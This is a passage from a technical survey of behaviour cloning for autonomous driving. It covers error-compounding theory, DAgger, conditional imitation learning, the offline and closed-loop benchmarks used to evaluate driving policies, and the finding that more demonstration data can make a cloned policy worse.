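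*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that quadratic growth occurs in some tasks, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. But a car in a wide lane can usually recover. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) advises reading *T* as the time over which a mistake can propagate, not as the full length of the task. If a drifting car is back on course within three seconds, each mistake causes at most 30 bad steps, and the expected number of bad steps over the minute is about 18.

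Ross and colleagues found clear evidence that covariate shift can make a policy drive badly even when it predicts well. They used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. They trained a simple linear policy to copy a human player's steering. By Bagnell's account, the clone fell off three or four times a lap. More laps of human driving did not help, because nearly all of them were alike and few showed how to recover. Bagnell also rules out overfitting, since the clone's error on held-back recordings was close to its training error. The same kind of policy drove well after a different training procedure, so the linear policy was not too simple for the task.

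### DAgger and the possibility of recovery

That procedure was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, while the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each situation. The computer records these actions without carrying them out.
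3. The engineer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. The engineer repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can take control for a fraction of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of training data. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. Ross and colleagues also cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The cloned character often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and so never demonstrated how to get free. With DAgger, the character got stuck during training, so the expert labelled those situations with the actions needed to get free.

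The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of *T* with a measure of how costly a mistake is to undo. Imagine that the policy takes one wrong action and then hands control to the expert. Let *u* be the largest increase in total cost that can follow. Now start with the expert in control for the whole drive and give the policy one more step at a time. Each extra step adds at most *u* times the chance of a mistake there, so

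$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

*J* is the expected total cost, π\* is the expert, and ε_π is the policy's error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. DAgger lowers this error rate by collecting its training data in those situations. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε_N plus a constant. ε_N is the lowest average error any single policy could achieve over all the situations visited in training.

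The proof assumes unlimited driving in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well anyway. In one project, a drone trained with DAgger flew between trees almost as well as a human pilot.

The critical assumption is that the expert can recover from mistakes. If the expert can always get the car back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the total error grows in proportion to *T*. If a mistake cannot be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, and quadratic growth returns. A half-metre drift is easy to correct in an empty lane but may not be beside a concrete barrier. DAgger can teach recovery only from positions where the expert can still recover, and reaching them with a half-trained policy on a real machine is dangerous.

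### When a longer drive is no harder to imitate

Bagnell concludes that one "cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic under certain assumptions. The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given and limits the damage it can do. Foster, Block and Misra instead ask how many recorded drives a clone needs. They study BC for policies that output probabilities, using the logarithmic loss, so training maximises

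$$\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The inner sum is the log probability that the policy would choose all the recorded actions in one drive, so training compares policies on whole drives.

If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a drive is at most log|Π|/*n*, ignoring constant factors, where *n* is the number of recorded drives and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. This bound does not depend on the length of the drive. A departure can lose at most *R*, the largest total reward a drive can earn, so the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about *R* log|Π|/*n*.

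If the car's only reward is one point for arriving safely, this bound is the same for a one-minute drive and a one-hour drive. If it can earn a point at every step, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T*. Earlier theory had guaranteed that rate only for interactive methods such as DAgger.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound. In the earlier example, a mistake rate of 0.001 meant that 45% of minute-long drives contained a mistake. Foster and colleagues show that more recordings reduce that percentage, and that the number of recordings needed does not depend on the length of the drive. But for only 1% of minute-long drives to contain a mistake, scattered mistakes would have to occur just once in 60,000 steps.

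The result requires the expert's exact policy to be among those available. The same parameters must also apply at every step, so that each moment of a long drive adds information about them. With separate parameters for each step, the extra factor of *T* returns. If the expert's actions are partly random and every step can earn reward, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to recoverability restores linear growth. Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger and other interactive methods cannot improve on BC with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about the policies.

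The term log|Π| can be very large. If ALVINN's 5,000 or so connections each used 16 bits, there would be 2^80,000 possible networks, a number whose natural logarithm is about 55,000. The bound would become informative only with more than 55,000 recorded drives, although ALVINN learned to follow a road in five minutes.

In practice, cloning does better than the bound suggests. Foster and colleagues cloned experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the clone's relative shortfall did not grow as the tasks became longer. Those experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably easier for a network to represent than a human driver's behaviour.

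### Continuous steering and exponential growth

Steering angles are continuous, so counting exact matches is the wrong way to measure the clone's error. If the human steers 2 degrees and the clone steers 2.01, this is a mistake under a right-or-wrong count. By that standard ε is close to one, and the quadratic bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain that the analysis of Foster and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it requires a closeness to the expert that a learner cannot achieve when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous. An engineer can instead measure how far the clone's steering angle is from the human's on average, but then has to work out how much those small differences grow.

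Suppose that each step multiplies the vehicle's distance from the expert's path by a constant. With a factor of 0.95, a disturbance of one centimetre dies away, and control engineers call such a system exponentially stable. With a factor of 1.05 and ten steps a second, the same disturbance grows to 1.3 metres after ten seconds and 173 metres after 20.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a simple clone's errors can compound even in a stable system. In the tasks they construct, the system is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert's policy is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes gradually with the situation. If the clone is also smooth and deterministic, its error in operation can still exceed its error in the situations the expert encounters by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

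The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and too few recordings for the learner to tell which system it is in. Each expert's reactions keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates the recordings will amplify its own errors in one of the systems. The result depends on the form of the policy, not on the training algorithm, so offline RL on the same expert recordings has the same weakness.

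If the system can be unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors, whatever kind of policy it uses. The learner then needs to interact with the expert or the system, or to have some other source of knowledge.

For stable systems, more complex policies can help. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them into an action, so the randomness in its actions can vary with the situation. A policy can also use action chunking, which means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before using a new observation. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a simulated system they had designed to be difficult. BC with squared error accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and choosing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Doing nothing gave larger errors at first but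 eventually gave smaller errors than all the learned policies, because the system settled by itself.

A policy that commits to several actions at a time has fewer chances to react to its own errors and amplify them, but it also reacts later to everything else. At ten actions per second, eight actions last 0.8 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time.

Better demonstrations can help even plain BC. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that its compounding error is limited if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. This holds even if the system would be unstable without control. Pomerleau's shifted images and the noise that Codevilla and colleagues later added to driving demonstrations widened the data in a similar way.

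### Which assumptions a car on a road meets

The results do not contradict each other, because they measure different errors and rely on different assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions | How the shortfall can grow with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, BC | Known rate of mistakes on the expert's situations, cost of at most one per step | Quadratically |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | Expert labels the learner's situations, mistakes are cheap to undo | Roughly linearly |
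| Foster and colleagues, BC with logarithmic loss | Consistent expert that the learner can represent exactly, shared parameters | Not at all if total reward is fixed, linearly if every step earns reward |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, smooth deterministic clone | Continuous actions, unknown but stable dynamics | Exponentially in the worst case |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, BC on spread data | Continuous actions, smooth expert that keeps the system stable | Limited |

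A driving policy can choose from a fixed list of steering angles, so its exact matches with the human driver can be counted. It would still have trouble meeting the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, because human drivers do not steer identically every time they pass the same spot, and they use information from mirrors, hearing and memory that a single camera image lacks. Bagnell calls the assumption that the learner can represent the expert exactly "generally far too strict".

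Lane keeping falls between the stable and unstable cases. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second points one degree away from the direction of the lane and the driver holds the wheel straight, it drifts sideways by about half a metre every second. Its distance from the intended path grows steadily, rather than shrinking or growing exponentially. The exponential result for stable systems therefore does not apply directly, and the result for unstable systems describes a skid better than it describes ordinary driving.

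The favourable result for spread data requires a driver who keeps the car stable, which a competent driver does. It also requires data from a spread of positions and headings. Ordinary driving logs are less likely to provide this because they stay close to the middle of the lane, but shifted images can add some of the missing positions and headings.

The theory also assumes that the roads at deployment resemble the roads in training, and Pomerleau found that this assumption fails easily. He trained a network on less than two miles of highway with grass along the left side. The visible patch of grass grew as the van moved left, so its size was a good guide to the correct steering angle. The network relied heavily on the patch and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. On images where a guardrail had replaced the grass, the steering error more than doubled, and Pomerleau concluded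 that the van would have left the road and crashed.

The cause was a change in the scenery, so practice at recovering from drift would not have been enough. Passing cars caused similar trouble. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the network could then steer erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau added artificial versions of such features to the training images, but this works only for features the engineer thinks to include.

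## Codevilla et al. 2018: driving by command, and testing on recorded data

ALVINN could follow a road, but nobody could tell it which road to take. Pomerleau reported that at a fork the network might output two very different directions, one for each branch, and that the steering then often swung between them. Two 2018 conference papers led by Felipe Codevilla of the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona address what a cloned policy still needed before it could drive across a town. One gives the policy navigation commands, and the other examines whether an engineer can tell from recordings alone which policy will drive well.

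### Why a clone cannot choose a turn

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, trace the trouble at forks to behaviour cloning's assumption that the expert's action depends only on what the car observes. At a junction, a driver may see the same image on two days but turn left on one and right on the other, because the destination is different. As with the box in the lane, training on squared error averages the two actions, which at a T-junction steers the car straight off the road. More recordings would not help, since none of them contains the destination.

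Their remedy is to record the driver's intention as well. Each training example holds an observation *o*, a command *c* and an action *a*, and training minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

The four commands are to follow the road, or to turn left, go straight or turn right at the next junction. The human driver pressed a button when approaching a junction, much as drivers use their indicators. When the policy drives, a passenger or a route planner supplies the command.

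Codevilla and colleagues built two networks that use it. In the command-input network, separate modules process the image, the speed and the command, and a final module combines their outputs into steering and acceleration. Nothing forces this network to make use of the command. The branched network has a separate output module for each command:

$$F(i, m, c^k) = A^k\big(J(i, m)\big)$$

*J* is the shared part that processes the image *i* and the speed *m*, and the command only selects which module *A* produces the action. The right-turn module trains only on examples recorded under the right-turn command, so it cannot average right turns with left ones. This design requires a fixed list of commands, whereas the command-input network could also accept a continuous signal.

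### Disturbing the driver on purpose

The recordings also had to include recoveries, because errors compound, as they had with ALVINN. Codevilla and colleagues used one camera facing forward and two turned 30 degrees to the sides, but policies trained this way were still not robust enough. They therefore had the computer add a disturbance to the driver's steering during part of the data collection. The disturbance rose and fell over a second or more, so the car drifted gradually off course. In one recorded example, the car drifts right for about a second, and the driver takes another second and a half to bring it back.

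The training data include the driver's own steering but not the disturbance. This answers Pomerleau's objection that a network would learn deliberate swerves. Swerving in traffic would still be dangerous, but Codevilla and colleagues collected their data in a simulator and with a small remote-controlled truck. Strong disturbances exhausted the driver, so they made up only about 12 minutes of the two hours recorded in the simulator.

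### Results in the simulator and on the truck

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. The policies trained in one of its towns, then drove 50 routes there and 50 in another town, each with its start and goal at least a kilometre apart. A run succeeded if the car reached the goal within the time limit. The truck was one-fifth the size of a real one. Its policy learned from two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area, then drove a route with 14 junctions. A person intervened if the truck missed the same turn twice, hit something or stayed off the road for more than five seconds.

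| Policy | Success, Town 1 (training) | Success, Town 2 (new) | Truck: missed turns | Truck: interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Direction to the goal, no command | 24% | 30% | not tested | not tested |
| Command as extra input | 78% | 52% | 11.1% | 2.33 |
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Branched, no disturbances | 56% | 22% | 24.4% | 8.67 |
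| Branched, no image augmentation | 80% | 0% | 73% | 39 |
| Branched, shallower network | 46% | 14% | not tested | not tested |

A continuous pointer towards the goal was little better than no directions, because the car eventually left the road to take a short cut. Including twelve minutes of disturbed driving in the training data almost tripled the success rate in the new town. Image augmentation, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and tone and adds blur, noise and blanked-out patches, raised the success rate there from zero to 64%. The truck also depended heavily on augmentation, perhaps because most of its training data came from sunny days and its tests took place under cloud. The truck trained without augmentation made only one run, because Codevilla and colleagues did not want to break it, while the other truck figures are averages of three runs.

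The success rates overstate how well the policies drove, because a car could collide or leave its lane and still succeed by arriving in time. The NoCrash benchmark closed this loophole in 2019. In Town 2, the branched policy averaged 1.18 kilometres between such infractions, on routes of at least one kilometre. The human driver had also ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the policy could not learn to obey them.

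Later systems still have trouble with commands. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that score many candidate paths and pick one. These planners followed the recorded driver's command well, but failed to follow more than 30% of the alternative commands at junctions. Lane positions from a map can be a poor substitute for a command. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), the map program that supplied these positions always took the first branch at a junction, whichever way the expert was about to go.

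A command also does not specify speed. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, ran two expert driving programs through the same hard-braking scenario and found that they braked at markedly different points. A clone trained on both would have the same averaging problem with braking as it had with steering.

### Equal errors, unequal drivers

A team that cannot let an untested policy drive can instead choose the candidate with the lowest prediction error on held-back recordings. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well this works in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 command-following policies in CARLA, varying the amount of data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), cameras, disturbances, network depth, loss and augmentation. At several stages of training, they measured each policy's prediction error and its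 success rate on 25 drives. The policies controlled only the steering, while a program with full knowledge of the simulated town controlled the throttle and brake.

Two policies with the same error can drive very differently, as an invented example shows. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 10 metres per second on a straight road, where the correct steering angle is always zero. Policies A and B both make ten decisions a second, every decision is off by one degree, and neither policy corrects for drift.

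| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering errors in degrees (left is positive) | +1, −1, −1, +1, repeating | +1, +1, +1, +1, repeating |
| Average absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Sideways drift after 2 seconds | under 1 cm | 1.3 m |
| Sideways drift after 3 seconds | under 1 cm | 2.9 m |

Policy A's errors cancel out, but Policy B follows an arc with a radius of about 155 metres and would hit a barrier one metre to its left in under two seconds.

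In Town 2, two of the policies Codevilla and colleagues trained had the same average squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its drives and the other 56%. They also examined a pair with similar errors. One policy crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. On the recordings, the main visible difference was that the first policy briefly made a large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

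They then calculated how strongly prediction error correlated with success in the new town among the half of the policies with the lowest errors. A value of 1 would mean that the error predicted success perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not predict success.

| Recordings used for the test | Error measure | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, steering disturbed | Squared error | 0.54 |
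| Three cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Front camera | Error above a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |

The largest improvement came from using recordings from side cameras. These show the road roughly as a car that had turned off course would see it, so they test some of the situations a policy reaches through its own mistakes. Changing the error measure also helped. In 12 comparisons, Codevilla and colleagues correctly chose the best policy ten times using the relative-error measure and six times using squared error.

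Adding up errors over successive steps would immediately reveal a steady bias like policy B's, but it did not improve the correlation, so steady bias was evidently not the main reason the tested policies failed. Errors in turns are a more likely cause, and turns are rare enough that these errors barely affect the average. On real dashboard recordings, where Codevilla and colleagues could only measure predictions, three networks scored between 90.0% and 90.4% on straight driving but 32.4%, 49.3% and 50.7% in turns.

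The correlations come from one simulator, and leaving out the worse half of the policies tends to lower them by narrowing the range of performance. But an engineer choosing among good candidates faces the same narrow range.

### What newer tests let the policy change

Current benchmarks differ in how far a policy's actions affect the rest of the test. NAVSIM, built from real recordings, was an early step beyond prediction error. A policy receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds, and a simple simulation carries out the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the score as

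$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC falls to a half or zero if the policy is at fault in a collision, and DAC is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms reward a safe time to collision, comfort and progress. The policy never receives an image that results from its own driving, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the test as open-loop.

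The second version of NAVSIM adds what Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, call pseudo-simulation. Before any policy takes the test, software renders about a dozen views around the place the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The policy plans once from the real image and once from each rendered view. The final score is

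$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_2^{\,i},\qquad \hat w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *s*₁ is the score of the first plan, *s*₂ⁱ is the score from view *i*, *x*ᵢ is the position of that view, and *x̂* is where the first plan ended. With σ² = 0.1 and distances in metres, a view half a metre from *x̂* has 29% of the weight of a view exactly there, and a view one metre away has less than 1%. The first plan therefore determines how much each existing view counts, but it cannot add new views.

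HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey reconstruct recorded streets in three dimensions and render a new image from wherever the policy has driven. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes each step in AlpaSim, which is made by the chip company NVIDIA, as an action by the policy followed by a new sensor view. Bench2Drive also produces a new view after each action, but in CARLA, where the scenery is artificial but the traffic reacts.

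| Test | What the policy's actions change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Nothing | Images, route, traffic |
| NAVSIM, first version | The car's path for four seconds | The image, the traffic |
| NAVSIM, second version | The car's path, nearby vehicles' reactions, the weight of each later view | The set of views |
| HUGSIM | The car's path, all later images, the state of scripted vehicles | The recorded surroundings |
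| AlpaSim, 2026 challenge | The car's path, all later images | The traffic, which repeats the recording |
| Odyssey, non-reactive version | The car's path, all later images | The traffic, which does not react |
| Bench2Drive | The car's path, all later images, the traffic's reactions | The artificial town |

Replayed traffic can make a sound policy look dangerous. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that stops on time but sets off later than the human did, so the replayed vehicle behind runs into it. *AETHER* (2026) reports that tests of this kind systematically attribute such collisions to the policy. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in HUGSIM, where a quarter of the scenarios deliberately steer another vehicle into the car. A replay of the human's recorded drive, which cannot take evasive action, scored 0.88 without inserted vehicles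 and 0.15 with them.

### Whether open-loop rankings survive

Distance from the human's path remains a poor guide to how well a system drives. Wang and colleagues compared it with Bench2Drive driving scores for seven published methods and found no significant correlation. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be ideal, though the seven pairs they list give about −0.14. NAVSIM's first score matched the Bench2Drive rankings much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. SafeDrive was a clear exception, coming third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It was the best at avoiding collisions, but Wang and colleagues argue that it lost points because its caution made it drive too slowly.

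Eight methods is a small sample, and they differ in cameras and training data as well as in planning. Cao and colleagues tested pseudo-simulation on 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single plan. Those planners received the true positions of everything around them, so the result supports the two-stage scoring but is little evidence about the rendered images. A separate check suggests that the images are good enough. One camera-based policy scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, and 44.2 on the shifted views, so most of the loss came from being off the human's path.

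The scores in *Lao Siji* can be compared directly across four benchmarks. The extended score adds rules such as obeying traffic lights, but here it is computed from ordinary recorded frames, without the shifted views.

| Policy | NAVSIM | NAVSIM, extended | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
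| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage (trained in AlpaSim) | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji (trained in AlpaSim) | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The two policies that practised in AlpaSim rank near the bottom on NAVSIM but lead on AlpaSim and Odyssey, so open-loop scores leave out most of what a policy gains from practice. Among the other four, the extended score gives the same order as two of the three closed-loop tests, HUGSIM and Odyssey. On the third, AlpaSim, the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot comes first of the four despite having the lowest NAVSIM scores, and DrivoR is slightly ahead of WA-JEPA.

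Tests on recorded data also greatly overstate how well each of these policies drives. *LaWanle* ran a separate test on 269 turns from the three reconstruction-based simulators. On NAVSIM, four leading policies produced an acceptable plan for 86–95% of turns. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, they completed 9–68%, depending on the policy and the simulator. *SafeDriveVLA* found a similar gap for spoken-style instructions. Command-following that looked sound on recordings did not carry over to driving, and success at lane changes fell to 0%.

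*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) therefore tests command following in closed loop in CARLA, with no other traffic and every light green, so that neither traffic nor a red light can explain a policy's failure to follow a command.

In the failed turns in *LaWanle*, as in the invented example, the direction of a small error mattered more than its size. The researchers took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees, which rescued 36 of the turns. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued three. Late commands and inaccurate routes did not explain the failures.

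Results also differ between closed-loop tests. WA-JEPA completed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim. For five of the policies, the developers had trained the policy or reported results on one of the benchmarks. These policies completed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. Results also depend on the choice of roads. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that a policy without cameras scored 32.2% on a part of HUGSIM where the camera-based DrivoR scored 36.4%, probably because the scenarios came from only 12 routes, most of them straight. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts how a vehicle will perform on a real road.

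## Codevilla et al. 2019: the NoCrash benchmark and the effect of more data

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the NoCrash benchmark, in which a drive that includes a crash no longer counts as a success. They used it to test how well a cloned policy handles traffic and whether training on more recordings improves it. Their policy was the best of those they compared, but it failed most of its drives in dense traffic, and training it on ten times as much data often made it worse.

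### A scripted expert and 100 hours of recordings

The expert was a program that read the exact map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian from the CARLA simulator. Researchers call this privileged information because the policy that learns from the expert does not receive it. Codevilla and colleagues programmed the expert to follow the centre of the lane at 35 km/h and to take turns at about 15 km/h. It slowed for a visible pedestrian less than 15 metres away and stopped for one less than 5 metres away. It also stopped when the vehicle in front came within 5 metres. It never overtook or changed lanes, so a policy could not learn to do either from its driving.

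The team recorded more than 400 hours of this driving, all in Town 1, and filtered out simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases. The remaining 100 hours make up the CARLA100 data set. Its 2,373 drives last one to five minutes each and cover four kinds of weather, with 30 to 70 other vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians in the town. As in 2018, the software sometimes pushed the car off course, and the training data kept only the expert's corrections. Most of the experiments used a 10-hour subset.

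These conditions favour behaviour cloning because the expert, unlike human drivers, obeys the rules and follows the same script every time. Codevilla and colleagues deliberately chose good demonstrations to find which limitations remain despite them.

### The CILRS network

The policy, CILRS, is a deeper version of the command-following network from 2018, with the same inputs. Its image-processing part has 34 layers and was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on driving data. A second output predicts the car's speed, which Codevilla and colleagues added to keep the car from getting stuck after a halt. Training minimises the absolute error because their 2018 study found that it tracks driving performance better than squared error does.

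Performance depended on the network's depth. The eight-layer network from 2018, trained on the new recordings, mostly learned the long stretches in which the expert stood still at traffic lights. A 50-layer network also did clearly worse than the 34-layer one, which suggests that the deeper network overfitted.

### What counts as a failure

NoCrash has 25 routes in each of two towns. Town 1, where the expert drove, has 2.9 kilometres of road, and Town 2 has 1.4. The policy drives every route with no traffic, with regular traffic and with dense traffic, in the four training weathers and in two new ones. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within a time limit, and any collision above a set force ends the episode as a failure.

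Ending the episode also makes crashes easier to count. The older CARLA benchmark let the car continue after an infraction, so it was unclear whether a car that left the road and then hit something had committed one infraction or two. Running a red light does not end a NoCrash episode unless a collision follows, so a drive can count as successful even if the car ran a red light.

### The best policy available, and an unsafe one

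The table gives success rates in per cent. "New" means Town 2 in the new weathers.

| Policy | Extra labels in training | Empty, training | Regular, training | Dense, training | Empty, new | Regular, new | Dense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 branched policy | None | 79 | 60 | 21 | 24 | 13 | 2 |
| CAL | Quantities relevant to driving | 81 | 73 | 42 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| MT | The type of object at each pixel | 84 | 54 | 13 | 57 | 32 | 14 |
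| CILRS | None | 97 | 83 | 42 | 90 | 56 | 24 |

CILRS outscored both methods that used extra labels, except in dense traffic under training conditions, where CAL matched it. It also did well on the older CARLA benchmark, although other methods scored a few points higher on some of the simpler tasks. One of these, CIRL, was trained with practice in the simulator. With some traffic, CIRL completed 82% of drives in training conditions and 62% in new ones, while CILRS completed 92% and 90%.

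These results support using behaviour cloning as a baseline and starting point. A better network and good demonstrations improved performance more than extra labels did, and the policy needed no practice. But the results only compare methods with each other, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy should be used in a car.

The causes of failure show that CILRS is unsafe, regardless of how it compares with other policies. Codevilla and colleagues report that in dense traffic, in the town and weather it had trained in, CILRS hit a pedestrian in 24% of episodes, a vehicle in 18% and something else in 13%. In the new town and weather, it hit a pedestrian in 14% and a vehicle in 37%. Even on empty streets, it ran 47% of red lights in training conditions and 64% in new ones.

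The 90% success rate on empty streets in the new town, Town 2, in unfamiliar weather also needs some caution. In familiar weather, which should have been easier, CILRS succeeded in only 66% of episodes there on empty streets, 49% with regular traffic and 23% with dense traffic. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work found the same oddity, but they don't explain it.

### Ten hours against a hundred

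To measure the effect of data, Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times each with different random seeds. Ten hours gave the best average in most conditions, particularly in dense traffic and unfamiliar surroundings. The appendix gives success rates for 10 and 100 hours, which differ slightly from those above because of rounding.

| Test conditions | Empty, 10 h | Empty, 100 h | Regular, 10 h | Regular, 100 h | Dense, 10 h | Dense, 100 h |
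|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 83% | 87% | 43% | 42% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 77% | 80% | 47% | 38% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 50% | 49% | 23% | 21% |
| New town and weather | 91% | 55% | 57% | 43% | 25% | 13% |

The extra 90 hours of data worsened results mostly in the bottom row. In the other rows, they made little difference or helped slightly, except in dense traffic in new weather.

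In the new town and weather, the policy trained on 100 hours did not crash more often than the one trained on less data. On empty streets, collisions fell from 5% of episodes to 3%, while timeouts rose from 4% to 42%. With regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%. The main effect of the extra data was that the car failed to reach its destination more often, in many cases because it stopped and did not start again.

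More data also affected red-light violations differently in familiar and unfamiliar places. With 100 hours of data, violations fell from 47% to 27% in training conditions but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather. Most of what the policy learned about traffic lights seems to have been specific to Town 1.

The result also depends on the network's initial weights. When Codevilla and colleagues left out ImageNet pretraining, the policies trained on 100 hours of data had the highest success rates, but these were still lower than 10 hours could achieve with pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that more data can hurt a cloned driving policy, but not that 10 hours is generally enough.

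### Whether biased data explain the decline

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to bias in the data. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and complicated reactions are rare, so variety grows more slowly than the hours of driving recorded. All of CARLA100 comes from the same 2.9 kilometres of road. They also noticed that the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the recordings.

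An invented example shows how rare events get lost. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one frame out of a thousand. The average loss is then

$$L = 0.999\,L_{\text{common}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

If the policy's error on the rare, dangerous frames is 1, halving it lowers the average error by 0.0005. Lowering the error on every ordinary frame by about 0.0005 has the same effect, so training gives little weight to getting the dangerous frames right.

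But this does not explain why more data would make the policy worse. At ten frames a second, 10 hours contain 360 of the rare frames and 100 hours contain 3,600, but their weight in the loss stays the same. The explanation needs another step, such as the network increasingly overfitting to the streets of Town 1 as it sees them repeatedly. That would explain the collapse in the new town and weather, but it is less consistent with the results for the new town in familiar weather, where 100 hours raised success on empty streets from 66% to 72%.

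Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that a larger data set can produce a worse policy even when it is no more biased. They built simulated robot-arm tasks in which a program generates human-like demonstrations, so they could draw small and large data sets from the same distribution. One task was to move a block, with 10,000 or 50,000 demonstrations. The other was to put blocks in a drawer, open a window and lock both, with 10,000 or 30,000. They repeated the comparison with four independently drawn data sets of each size. In both tasks, the larger data sets produced slightly worse policies, and the difference was statistically significant.

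Park and Levine considered three explanations:

- **The loss is a poor guide to performance.** The squared error of the policy's actions tracked success better than the training loss did, but it did not account for the reversal.
- **The network is too small for the larger data set.** A network four times as large, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal.
- **Overfitting helps the policy stay on familiar ground.** A policy that has nearly memorised its data may follow the closest demonstration, and so drift less into situations nobody recorded. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this and leave the question open.

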